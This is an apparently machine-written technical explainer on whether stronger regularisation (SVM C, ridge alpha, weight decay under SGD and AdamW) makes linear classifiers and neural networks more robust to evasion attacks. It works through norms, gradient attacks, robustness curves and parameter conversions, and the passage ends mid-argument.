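# Regularisation Strength and Adversarial Robustness: Weight Decay, Ridge Penalties and the SVM's C

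## Evasion attacks and how robustness is measured

Regularisation penalises a machine-learning model for large weights during training, usually to stop it from fitting noise in its training data. The weights are the numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs. Three settings control the strength of the penalty: the weight decay coefficient in neural networks, alpha in ridge regression, and C in support vector machines (SVMs, a widely used family of classifiers), where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Security researchers are interested in these settings because strong regularisation may also make a classifier harder to fool with an evasion attack, which is a change made to an input after training that causes the model to misclassify it.

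Most classifiers compute a score. A malware detector, for instance, assigns each file a number $g(x)$ and labels the file malicious if that number is zero or more, and legitimate if it is negative. Here $x$ is a list of features, such as pixel brightnesses or keyword counts. In a linear classifier the score is a weighted sum, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one weight per feature and a constant $b$. The inputs whose score is exactly zero form the decision boundary. The loss depends on both the score and the true label $y$ (+1 or −1). It is large when the score has the wrong sign and small when the score has the right sign and is far from zero; logistic regression uses $\log(1 + e^{-y\,g(x)})$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on a fixed set of data, whereas an evasion attack changes the input to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed.

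The usual example of an evasion attack is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel value going into GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, by .007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The shift is invisible to the eye, but it changed GoogLeNet's label for the photograph to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture.

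Malware differs in that people don't inspect it by eye. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked detectors that flag malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while appending one is easy, so their simulated attacker could only add keywords. They set the detector's threshold to give false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files. A linear SVM then missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. The attacker used a crude method, finding the keyword whose weight lowered the score fastest (usually /Linearized) and adding it repeatedly.

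### Budgets, norms and dual norms

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon, so any measurement of robustness needs a perturbation budget. This budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A norm is a rule for turning a list of changes into one size. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes over all features. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any feature, so an l-infinity budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1 at once.

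Different norms favour different attacks. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) reports that on images, l2 and l-infinity attacks change nearly all pixels slightly and look like a faint blur, while l1 attacks change a few pixels a lot and look like salt-and-pepper noise. For the PDF files, the l1 norm is the number of added keywords.

The same perturbation budget also allows changes of very different sizes under different norms. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) note in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that, with $d$ features, a perturbation of l-infinity size ε can have an l2 size of up to $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$ and an l1 size of up to $d\,\varepsilon$. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so an l-infinity budget of 0.1 permits an l2 change of up to 2.8 and an l1 change of up to 78.4.

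A reasonable ε depends on the data. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) treats 8/255 in l-infinity as a change that leaves the picture looking the same. At 32/255 the change is plainly visible and often alters what the picture shows, and in those cases a classifier would be right to change its answer. Outside images, the size of the change may not matter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that modified malware only has to keep working as malware. They still defend norm bounds as a research tool, arguing that a model that fails against attacks within those bounds will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, although passing doesn't guarantee that it will withstand them.

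One can calculate exactly how far an attacker with a given perturbation budget can shift a linear classifier's score. For example, a classifier might have two features with weights (3, 4) and face an attacker with a budget of 1.

- Under l-infinity the attacker moves both features by 1, and the score moves by 3 + 4 = 7.
- Under l1 the best plan is to spend everything on the feature with the larger weight, which moves the score by 4.
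- Under l2 the attacker moves in the direction of the weights, by (0.6, 0.8), and the score moves by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

Those results, 7, 4 and 5, are the l1, l-infinity and l2 norms of the weights. The norm that gives the largest effect of a unit perturbation on a linear score is the dual norm of the one that measures the budget. So l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other, and l2 is dual to itself. In general

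$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \, \|w\|_q ,$$

where $q$ marks the dual of $p$. It follows, as Göpfert and colleagues show, that the distance from an input to the boundary is its absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights. An input with a score of 10 in the example lies 10/7 ≈ 1.43 from the boundary in l-infinity, 2 in l2 and 2.5 in l1. Now compare a classifier with weights (5, 0). Its l2 norm is also 5, so an l2 attacker does equally well against either, but an l-infinity attacker moves its score by 5 instead of 7 and an l1 attacker by 5 instead of 4. Which of the two models is more robust depends on the norm.

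The l-infinity case explains why imperceptible changes can matter so much. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, the attacker can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than $\varepsilon$. They trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the unmodified digits and 99% after a shift of .25 per pixel, which leaves the digits easy for people to read.

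### Two attacks that serve as measuring tools

A neural network has no single weight vector that fixes the effect of a change. Its nearest equivalent is the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each input feature, which shows how fast the loss can rise as the input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method on it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \, \ell(x, y)\big).$$

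The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. It takes one backward pass through the network. For logistic regression, it finds the worst perturbation of l-infinity size at most ε. For a network, its perturbation may be far from the worst, because the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only close to $x$. Carlini and colleagues say that the method was not meant as a strong test and that evaluations should not rely on it alone.

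The projected-gradient attack takes many smaller steps. After each step it recomputes the gradient and, if the input has left the permitted region, moves it back to the nearest point inside. Carlini and colleagues recommend the version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) as the starting point for l-infinity budgets. A random first step is common because a search that begins at the original input can get stuck. For nonlinear models, Demontis and colleagues run the search a second time from the direction of a randomly chosen example of the opposite class.

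Both attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. In particular, the search may miss adversarial inputs within the budget because the model's gradients are misleading, a problem known as gradient masking.

### What the attacker knows

Computing an input gradient requires access to the model. An attack that uses full knowledge of the model is a white-box attack. Few real attackers have that knowledge, but Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming it, on the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands attackers who know less and have the same budget, but a model that withstands those attackers may still be vulnerable to a white-box attack.

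An attacker without access to the target model's internals has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, called the surrogate, on similar data, attacks the surrogate, and uses the resulting inputs on the target. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on only 100 PDF files labelled with the target's answers, a fifth as many files as the target was trained on. Their attacks evaded the target only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge of it. In a query attack, the attacker builds the altered input from the target's answers to chosen inputs. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, divide query attacks into score-based ones, which use the model's output probabilities, and decision-based ones, which use only the predicted label. Both kinds are limited in how many queries they can make.

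### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. In terms of errors, for a classifier $f$,

$$R(\varepsilon) = P\big(\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \text{ has } f(x') \ne y\big).$$

At ε = 0, robust error is the ordinary test error. An input that the model misclassifies without any perturbation counts as an error at every ε, so poor clean accuracy also lowers robust accuracy.

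For linear classifiers, the distance formula gives $R(\varepsilon)$ exactly if we ignore limits such as the range of pixel values. For networks, the exact value is usually infeasible to compute. An attack can miss adversarial inputs that exist, so, as *RobustBench* (2020) explains, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified methods, which prove that no adversarial input lies within the budget, give a lower bound that is often far below the true value. Most published robust accuracies for networks are upper bounds from attacks, so a better attack can only lower them.

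Plotting $R(\varepsilon)$ against ε shows how error changes with the attack budget. Göpfert and colleagues call this plot a robustness curve; security researchers often call it a security evaluation curve. The curve can only rise, and a working attack should take it to 100% if the budget is large enough. Carlini and colleagues use both facts to check whether somebody has run the attack properly.

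Many papers nonetheless report only one point on the curve. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only a single budget. They also showed that this can hide a reversal in ranking. In their constructed example, two classifiers separate the same data perfectly. At budget ε, the first has a robust error of 0 and the second 0.5; at 2ε, the first has an error of 1 and the second is still at 0.5. Models trained on CIFAR-10 behave similarly. The table gives robust errors under l-infinity attacks for three of the five training methods they compared.

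| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with a robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4/255 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 8/255 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs, performs best at a budget of 1/255 but is the worst of the four robust methods in the comparison by 8/255. Ordinary training already has an error of 0.99 at 4/255, so two ordinarily trained networks with quite different weight decay could look identical at the usual budgets and still differ at 1/255.

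Even on stronger benchmarks, the ranking of defences depends on the attack budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, re-ranked published defences at budgets other than the benchmark's reference value, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under l2. They prefer attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each input, because the resulting distances give accuracy under attack at every budget at once.

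### The claim under examination

The claim about regularisation is that making it stronger raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Demontis and colleagues come close to stating both parts. They argue that strongly regularised models have smaller input gradients and so resist evasion better, and they advise defenders to pick models that still do reasonably well on the original task. They restrict the comparison to models from the same learning algorithm. In their digit experiments, a weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest input gradients of all the models but was not the most vulnerable.

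If a strongly regularised model has higher clean error than a weakly regularised one but lower error at some larger budget, their error curves have to cross. Below the crossing point the weakly regularised model is more robust, and at very large budgets both fail completely. The claim that strong regularisation improves robustness can therefore be tested only at a stated budget and norm, and a result at one ε may support it when a result at another would not. Demontis and colleagues partly avoid this problem by choosing weakly and strongly regularised versions with similar test accuracy, so that the two curves start at about the same height.

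Even the first part may not always hold. Biggio and colleagues tested the linear SVM PDF detector with several values of C, and adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade it almost every time at each value.

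## What C, ridge alpha and weight decay control

A C of 0.01, a ridge alpha of 10 and a weight decay of 0.01 are on different scales, but each setting balances the error on the training data against the size of the weights. Writing out what each method minimises helps in converting between them.

An SVM minimises half the squared l2 norm of its weights plus C times the summed loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i\,g(x_i)\big).$$

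The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows linearly with the shortfall. *Support Vector Machines*, a chapter in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, gives the same objective with a separate variable for each shortfall. Logistic regression replaces the hinge loss with $\log(1+e^{-y\,g(x)})$ and keeps the rest of the objective. Because C multiplies the loss and not the penalty, a larger C means weaker regularisation.

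Ridge regression predicts a number instead of a class. A ridge classifier fits a ridge regression to the labels +1 and −1 and takes the sign of the prediction. The objective is the summed squared error plus alpha times the squared norm:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - g(x_i)\big)^2 + \alpha\|w\|_2^2 .$$

For neural networks, researchers usually average the loss over the training data:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 .$$

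In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) use this penalty with cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to more than two classes. They note that a small λ may let the network overfit, while a large λ can produce small weights that fit the training data poorly.

### Converting to one scale

Multiplying an objective by a positive number doesn't change which weights minimise it. Dividing the SVM objective by $nC$ gives the mean loss plus $\|w\|^2/(2nC)$, so

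$$\lambda = \frac{1}{nC}.$$

The same holds for logistic regression. Dividing the ridge objective by $2n$ gives the mean of half the squared error plus $\alpha\|w\|^2/(2n)$, so $\lambda = \alpha/n$. If the loss is the full squared error instead of half, $\lambda = 2\alpha/n$.

Demontis and colleagues trained their digit classifiers on 5,900 images each, at one weak and one strong setting per algorithm. The conversion gives these values of λ:

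| Classifier | Weak setting | λ | Strong setting | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C = 100 | 0.0000017 | C = 0.01 | 0.017 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | C = 100 | 0.0000017 | C = 1 | 0.00017 |
| Logistic regression | C = 10 | 0.000017 | C = 1 | 0.00017 |
| Ridge classifier | alpha = 1 | 0.00017 | alpha = 10 | 0.0017 |
| Neural network | weight decay 0 | 0 | weight decay 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row treats the network's weight decay as a penalty on the mean loss. The strongly regularised logistic regression and the weakly regularised ridge classifier have the same λ. The weak and strong settings differ by a factor of 10,000 for the linear SVM but only 10 for logistic regression and ridge. "Strongly regularised" in these experiments therefore means more strongly regularised than the other model in the same row.

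Anyone who copies a setting from published code also has to check the library's convention, because it can change. In the stable version of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, C defaults to 1.0, and an infinite C removes the penalty. From version 1.10, scikit-learn deprecates C for logistic regression in favour of alpha, and it plans to remove C in version 1.14. Alpha equals 1/C, so reusing a C of 0.01 as alpha turns a strong penalty into a weak one. The new alpha enters the objective as $\alpha\|w\|^2/(2n)$, so λ is again $\alpha/n$.

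The library's standard SVM classifier, SVC, and its faster routine for linear models, LinearSVC, can give different classifiers at the same C. SVC uses the hinge loss, whereas LinearSVC uses the squared hinge loss by default and also penalises the constant $b$.

### Why equal lambdas are not equal strengths

How far a given λ shrinks the weights depends on the loss on the other side of the balance. Take a training set of two points, $x = +1$ with label +1 and $x = -1$ with label −1, and a model with one weight $w$ and no constant. The weight that minimises the mean loss plus $\lambda w^2/2$ is:

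| Loss | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the squared error | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Logistic | 0.40 | 1.63 | 3.36 |

The hinge loss falls at a constant rate until $w$ reaches 1 and is flat after that, so the penalty doesn't change the fitted weight until λ exceeds 1. Squared error is smallest when $w$ is 1, and the penalty pulls the weight somewhat below that. The logistic loss keeps falling however large the weight becomes. On data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, the logistic weights grow without limit as λ goes to zero, so even a tiny penalty matters because only the penalty keeps them finite.

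So ranking an SVM, a logistic regression and a ridge classifier by λ is of little use. The same caution applies to model complexity, which Demontis and colleagues define as a learning algorithm's capacity to fit its training data.

Even within one algorithm, the effect of a given setting depends on the scale of the features. Demontis and colleagues divided their pixel values by 255 to scale them from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, a classifier that gives the same scores has weights 255 times smaller and a squared norm about 65,000 times smaller. Getting the same classifier on that scale therefore requires multiplying λ by about 65,000, which changes C = 0.01 to roughly C = 0.00000015.

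When features have different scales, the penalty suppresses those with small values more than the rest. If a data set records one distance in kilometres and the others in metres, the kilometre feature needs a larger weight to have the same influence, and the penalty discourages large weights. The scikit-learn documentation recommends scaling every feature to a common range, or to mean 0 and variance 1, before training an SVM, and applying the same scaling to the test inputs.

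At a fixed C, the penalty also has less influence as the training set grows, because the loss is summed over all examples while the penalty is added only once. With C = 1, λ is 0.0017 for 590 images and 0.00017 for 5,900. An attacker who trains a surrogate on a fifth of the target's data and copies the target's C gets a λ five times the target's.

Cross-validation, the usual way to choose C, has the same effect on a small scale because it trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. With five folds, each trial model trains on 4,720 of the 5,900 images, so its λ is 25% larger than the final model's at the same C. scikit-learn has a worked example on whether to correct C for this, and for l2 penalties it cites theory in favour of keeping C constant as the sample grows, which lets λ fall in proportion to $1/n$.

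### How alpha limits a ridge model

For ridge regression, we can work out exactly what the penalty does to the fitted model. If the features and labels are centred to have mean zero, and the training inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$, then the singular value decomposition of $X$ gives a set of perpendicular directions in feature space, each with a singular value $s_j$. The variance of the training data along direction $j$ is $s_j^2/n$.

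Setting the gradient of the ridge objective to zero gives

$$(X^\top X + \alpha I)\,w = X^\top y .$$

Along direction $j$, multiplying by $X^\top X$ is the same as multiplying by $s_j^2$. If $c_j$ is the component of $X^\top y$ in that direction, the weight vector has the component $c_j/(s_j^2+\alpha)$. Without the penalty it would be $c_j/s_j^2$. Ridge therefore multiplies each component by

$$\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\alpha}.$$

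Suppose a data set has three directions with singular values 10, 3 and 1. At alpha = 1, ridge multiplies the unpenalised weights along them by 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50. At alpha = 10 the factors are 0.91, 0.47 and 0.09, so the penalty leaves most of the weight along the first direction and removes nearly all of it along the third.

Adding up the factors gives the effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how many directions the model can still use to fit the data. In the example, it is 3 with no penalty, about 2.4 at alpha = 1 and about 1.5 at alpha = 10. A ridge model always has as many weights as features, so this measure describes its complexity better than the number of weights does.

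Dividing the top and bottom of the factor by $n$ turns it into the variance along the direction divided by that variance plus λ, so λ is the variance at which ridge halves the weight. For the strong ridge setting of Demontis and colleagues, with λ about 0.0017, a direction with variance 0.1 keeps 98% of its weight, one with variance 0.01 keeps 86%, and one with variance 0.0001 keeps 6%. No formula this simple holds for the hinge or logistic loss, because each training point's influence on the weights then depends on its score.

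### How C limits a support vector machine

In an SVM, C sets the balance between the width of the margin and the number and size of its violations. The margin is the band of inputs whose scores lie between −1 and +1. By the distance formula for linear classifiers, an input with a score of 1 is at l2 distance $1/\|w\|_2$ from the decision boundary, so smaller weights make a wider margin. A training point violates the margin and adds to the hinge loss if it lies inside the band or on the wrong side of the boundary. When C is small, violations add little to the objective, so the minimum has a wide margin with many points inside it. A large C makes the boundary bend (or tilt, in a linear SVM) towards classifying every training point correctly, even if this leaves a narrow margin.

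The dual problem gives another view of the same trade-off. It is an equivalent version of the SVM objective with one coefficient $a_i$ per training point instead of one weight per feature. The weights are then a sum over training points,

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, y_i\, x_i , \qquad 0 \le a_i \le C .$$

Points beyond the margin on the correct side have a coefficient of zero and no influence on the model. Points on the edge of the margin can have any coefficient from zero to C, and points that violate the margin have a coefficient of C. The cap comes from the slope of the hinge loss, which never exceeds 1. A mislabelled or outlying training point can therefore add at most C times its features to the weights, however badly the model misclassifies it.

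For the two training points at +1 and −1, $w$ is the sum of the two coefficients, each capped at C. If C is 0.5 or more, both coefficients are 0.5, so the weight is 1 and the points lie on the edges of the margin. If C is 0.25, both coefficients are 0.25, so the weight falls to 0.5. The margin then runs from −2 to +2, with both points inside it.

Raising C from 0.5 to 500 has no effect in this example. With any data set that the classifier can separate perfectly, the model stops changing above some value of C because no coefficient reaches the cap. Similarly, the user guide says that LinearSVC's predictions stop improving once C passes a threshold, although training can take up to ten times longer. An experiment that compares two large values of C may therefore compare nearly identical models.

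SVMs with a kernel have a second setting that limits complexity. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and it lets an SVM draw curved boundaries. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \exp\big(-\gamma\,\|x-x'\|_2^2\big),$$

and the score becomes $\sum_i a_i y_i K(x_i,x) + b$. Each training point with a nonzero coefficient adds a bump to the score, upwards or downwards depending on its label. C limits the height of each bump, and γ (gamma) sets its width, with a larger γ making it narrower. At the γ of 0.01 that Demontis and colleagues used, a bump has 78% of its full height at an l2 distance of 5 from its centre and 37% at a distance of 10. At a γ of 1 it would have practically vanished by a distance of 5.

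The width matters for robustness because a narrow bump is steep. For a bump of height 1, the steepest slope is $\sqrt{2\gamma/e}$, so multiplying γ by 100 makes it ten times steeper. A small C therefore doesn't guarantee a score that changes slowly with the input. The penalty also works differently here, because $\|w\|$ is no longer the size of the weights on individual pixels but a norm in the kernel's implicit feature space, which is infinite-dimensional for the RBF kernel. Isolating the effect of C requires holding γ fixed, as Demontis and colleagues did. The scikit-learn advice for finding the most accurate model is to search over C and γ together.

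### Weight decay and the l2 penalty

Nobody can solve for the best weights of a neural network directly, so training approaches them in many small steps. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step computes the gradient of the mean loss $L$ on a small batch of examples and moves the weights against it, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

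$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L(w).$$

Plain SGD with an l2 penalty performs this same update. The gradient of $\lambda\|w\|^2/2$ is $\lambda w$, so a step on the penalised loss gives $w - \eta(\nabla L(w) + \lambda w)$, which rearranges to the update above. Ghiasi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an initial learning rate of 0.1, and the best fixed λ in their search was 0.00089. With those values, each step shrinks every weight by about 0.009%. If the loss gradient were zero, ten thousand such steps would reduce a weight to 41% of its starting value.

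*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) starts from an older definition in which each step multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda$, without the learning rate $\eta$. The equivalent l2 coefficient is then $\lambda/\eta$. Under both definitions, changing the learning rate changes either the shrinkage per step or the equivalent penalty, so the coefficient alone doesn't determine the strength of regularisation.

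The equivalence breaks down for Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight separately. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradients are usually large therefore takes steps of about the same size as one whose gradients are usually small. If the loss includes an l2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient $\lambda w$ by the same square root. Suppose two weights both equal 1, λ is 0.01, and their gradients typically have sizes 10 and 0.1. Before multiplication by the learning rate, the penalty contributes about 0.01/10 = 0.001 to the first weight's step and 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 to the second's, so it shrinks the second weight about a hundred times faster.

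Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no l2 coefficient makes an l2 penalty equivalent to weight decay under Adam. If the rescaling of the gradient is written as a matrix $M$, an l2 penalty with coefficient $\lambda'$ shrinks the weights by $\eta\lambda' M w$, while weight decay, as they define it, shrinks them by $\lambda w$. The two can be equal for every $w$ only if $M$ multiplies all weights by the same number, and Adam's doesn't.

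Their remedy, AdamW, takes the decay out of the rescaled part. In the form that Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) give for current optimisers, the update is

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}},$$

where $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are the two running averages, corrected for their starting values. (In practice a small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) Every weight now shrinks by the same fraction per step, whatever its gradients.

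Loshchilov and Hutter trained a 26-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) over a grid of learning rates and penalties. Adam's best results with an l2 penalty were about as good as its best without one. AdamW did substantially better, and in longer runs its test error was about 15% lower than Adam's in relative terms. These errors were measured on unmodified images, so they don't show which version is more robust. But if an experiment varies the l2 penalty under Adam and finds no effect on robustness, it may have tested a penalty that had little effect on the network.

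It is less clear what AdamW minimises. Loshchilov and Hutter show that if Adam's rescaling stayed fixed throughout training, decoupled decay would equal an l2 penalty that is heavier on weights with large typical gradients, but the rescaling changes at every step. Chen and colleagues suggest that AdamW instead minimises the original loss subject to a limit of $1/\lambda$ on the absolute value of each weight, although they say nobody has proved that it converges to such a solution. The reasoning is that Adam's rescaled gradient rarely exceeds 1 in size and has to balance the decay $\lambda w$ at a resting point. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the limit is 100, far above the usual size of a network's weights. If this account is right, the decay probably acts mostly by changing the path that training takes, rather than by holding weights at the limit.

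Chen and colleagues also propose cautious weight decay, which shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's step would also move it towards zero. According to their analysis, this method optimises the original loss without an added penalty, so its λ has no equivalent value of C or alpha.

The effect of a weight decay setting also depends on the software. PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, runs AdamW through its Adam routine with a switch for decoupled decay turned on. With the switch off, the same weight_decay setting adds an l2 penalty instead. PyTorch's *AdamW* defaults to a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, which together shrink the weights by 0.001% per step. MosaicML's *composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* doesn't multiply the decay by the learning rate, so its default of 0.00001 gives the same shrinkage. Using PyTorch's 0.01 there would make the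 decay a thousand times stronger.

Loshchilov and Hutter found that the best decay coefficient falls as the number of training steps rises, since more steps give the decay more time to act. They suggest scaling it by $\sqrt{b/(BT)}$, where $b$ is the batch size, $B$ the number of training examples and $T$ the number of epochs, so training for four times as long halves the coefficient. They base this rule on only a few experiments. In networks with normalisation layers, even the size of the weights is an unreliable guide to how strongly the network responds to its input, because these layers cancel the scale of the weights that feed into them.

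## Why smaller weights should blunt an attack, and why size alone does not

The usual argument that strong regularisation makes a classifier harder to evade has four steps:

1. Regularisation shrinks the weights.
2. Smaller weights give smaller input gradients.
3. Within a budget of ε, an attacker can raise the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the input gradient.
4. A strongly regularised model therefore misclassifies fewer attacked inputs.

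Demontis and colleagues make a similar argument. The first three steps hold with some qualifications. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because an attacker needs to change the model's decision, and a small rise in the loss can be enough to do that.

### From small weights to small gradients

The first step is nearly true by definition. Suppose $w_1$ minimises the penalised loss at $\lambda_1$, and $w_2$ minimises it at a larger $\lambda_2$. Each does at least as well as the other at its own λ, which gives two inequalities. Adding them cancels the losses and leaves

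$$(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\big(\|w_2\|_2^2-\|w_1\|_2^2\big)\le 0 ,$$

so the norm of the weights can't grow as λ rises. It may stay the same, as it did for the hinge loss on two training points, and an individual weight may even grow while the norm falls.

The second step depends on which loss the gradient comes from. In the attacks of Demontis and colleagues, the attacker maximises $-y\,g(x)$. For a linear classifier the gradient of that loss is $-y\,w$, so its size is exactly the norm of the weights. For the logistic loss, the size is

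$$\frac{\|w\|}{1+e^{\,y\,g(x)}} ,$$

and the denominator changes with the weights too. Take the classifier with weights (3, 4) and a correctly classified input with a score of 10. The l2 norm of the gradient is $5/(1+e^{10})$, or about 0.0002. If we divide the weights and the constant $b$ by ten, the score falls to 1 and the gradient becomes $0.5/(1+e)$, or about 0.13. The weights are ten times smaller, but the gradient is nearly 600 times larger.

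For neural networks, the size of the weights gives only an upper bound on the effect of an attack. According to *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025), a change of size ε in the input can change the output by at most ε times the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. Weight decay lowers this bound, but the actual change in the output may already be far smaller. For example, if the first layer passes on only one feature and the second layer reads only a different one, the output never changes, yet the bound is still ε when both layers have a norm of 1.

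### How far an attack can raise the loss

The third step extends the calculation for linear scores to any model with an input gradient. Write $h$ for the gradient of the loss at $x$. For a small perturbation δ,

$$\ell(x+\delta,\,y)\approx \ell(x,y)+\delta\cdot h .$$

The attacker chooses $\delta$ to make $\delta\cdot h$ as large as the budget allows. The result for linear scores applies with the gradient in place of the weights, so the loss rises by about $\varepsilon\|h\|_q$, where $q$ again marks the dual norm. For an l2 budget, the limit $\varepsilon\|h\|_2$ follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the attacker reaches it with $\delta=\varepsilon h/\|h\|_2$. For an l-infinity budget, the fast gradient sign method gives the best perturbation, and for an l1 budget, the attacker puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest gradient.

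The approximation is exact for a linear classifier with the loss $-y\,g(x)$. Otherwise it works for small perturbations, or for larger ones if the loss has little curvature. Demontis and colleagues note that strong regularisation can reduce the curvature, which makes the approximation usable for larger perturbations.

The formula can fail badly with the logistic loss and large weights. In the example with a score of 10, an l2 budget of 2.5 lets the attacker lower the score by 12.5, to −2.5. The formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.0006, but it actually rises by 2.6. Dividing the weights by ten changes the predicted rise to 0.34 and the actual rise to 0.51. The smaller weights limit the rise in loss, but the model misclassifies the attacked input in both cases.

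### Rescaling the weights changes no decision

Dividing all the weights and the constant by ten divides every score by ten but does not change its sign. In the example, the input's score was 10 and the weight norm was 5, so the input was at l2 distance 2 from the boundary. After the division, the score is 1 and the norm is 0.5, so the distance is still 2. An attacker needs a budget of more than 2 to succeed against either classifier.

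Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, use this fact to question the standard explanation of weight decay. Since every positive multiple of a weight vector gives the same boundary, they see no obvious reason for small weights to generalise better. They extend the point to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if positive and zero otherwise. Without constants or normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights of an $l$-layer network by a positive number $c$ multiplies its outputs by $c^l$. Halving every weight in a five-layer network therefore divides both the outputs and the upper bound from the layer norms by 32, but the network gives every input, attacked or not, the same label as before.

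Other researchers had proposed that a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, determines how vulnerable it is. Galloway and colleagues reply that rescaling the outputs changes this constant without changing any prediction. So a gradient indicates robustness only when compared with the score the attacker has to overcome.

This helps explain why the logistic regression with the largest input gradients was not the most vulnerable model in the digit experiments. Demontis and colleagues restrict the comparison to one learning algorithm, but the difficulty remains because stronger regularisation usually lowers the scores along with the gradients.

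Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, make a similar objection to the idea that high dimension explains adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that the attacker's shift in the score grows with the number of features. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score grows too, if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. They trained linear SVMs to tell 3s from 7s on the original 28 × 28 MNIST images and on versions enlarged to 200 × 200. Both SVMs had a test error of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took l2 perturbations of size 4.6 and 31 respectively, about the same change per pixel, and the perturbations looked equally strong.

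The boundary of a linear classifier depends only on the direction of the weight vector and on the constant term divided by that vector's norm. Regularisation can therefore affect robustness only by turning the boundary or sliding it. Sliding moves the boundary away from one class and towards the other, so with two equally large classes the average distance stays the same. The boundary has to turn to gain distance from both classes.

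### How a weight penalty turns the boundary

The penalty on its own has no preferred direction, since it charges the same for every weight vector of a given length. It can turn the boundary only by changing how the loss weighs the training points. Galloway and colleagues write the score as $\|w\|_2\,d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The logistic loss is then

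$$\log\big(1+e^{-\|w\|_2\,y\,d(x)}\big),$$

and the norm of the weights sets the scale on which the loss measures distance. They interpret weight decay as a way of controlling that scale.

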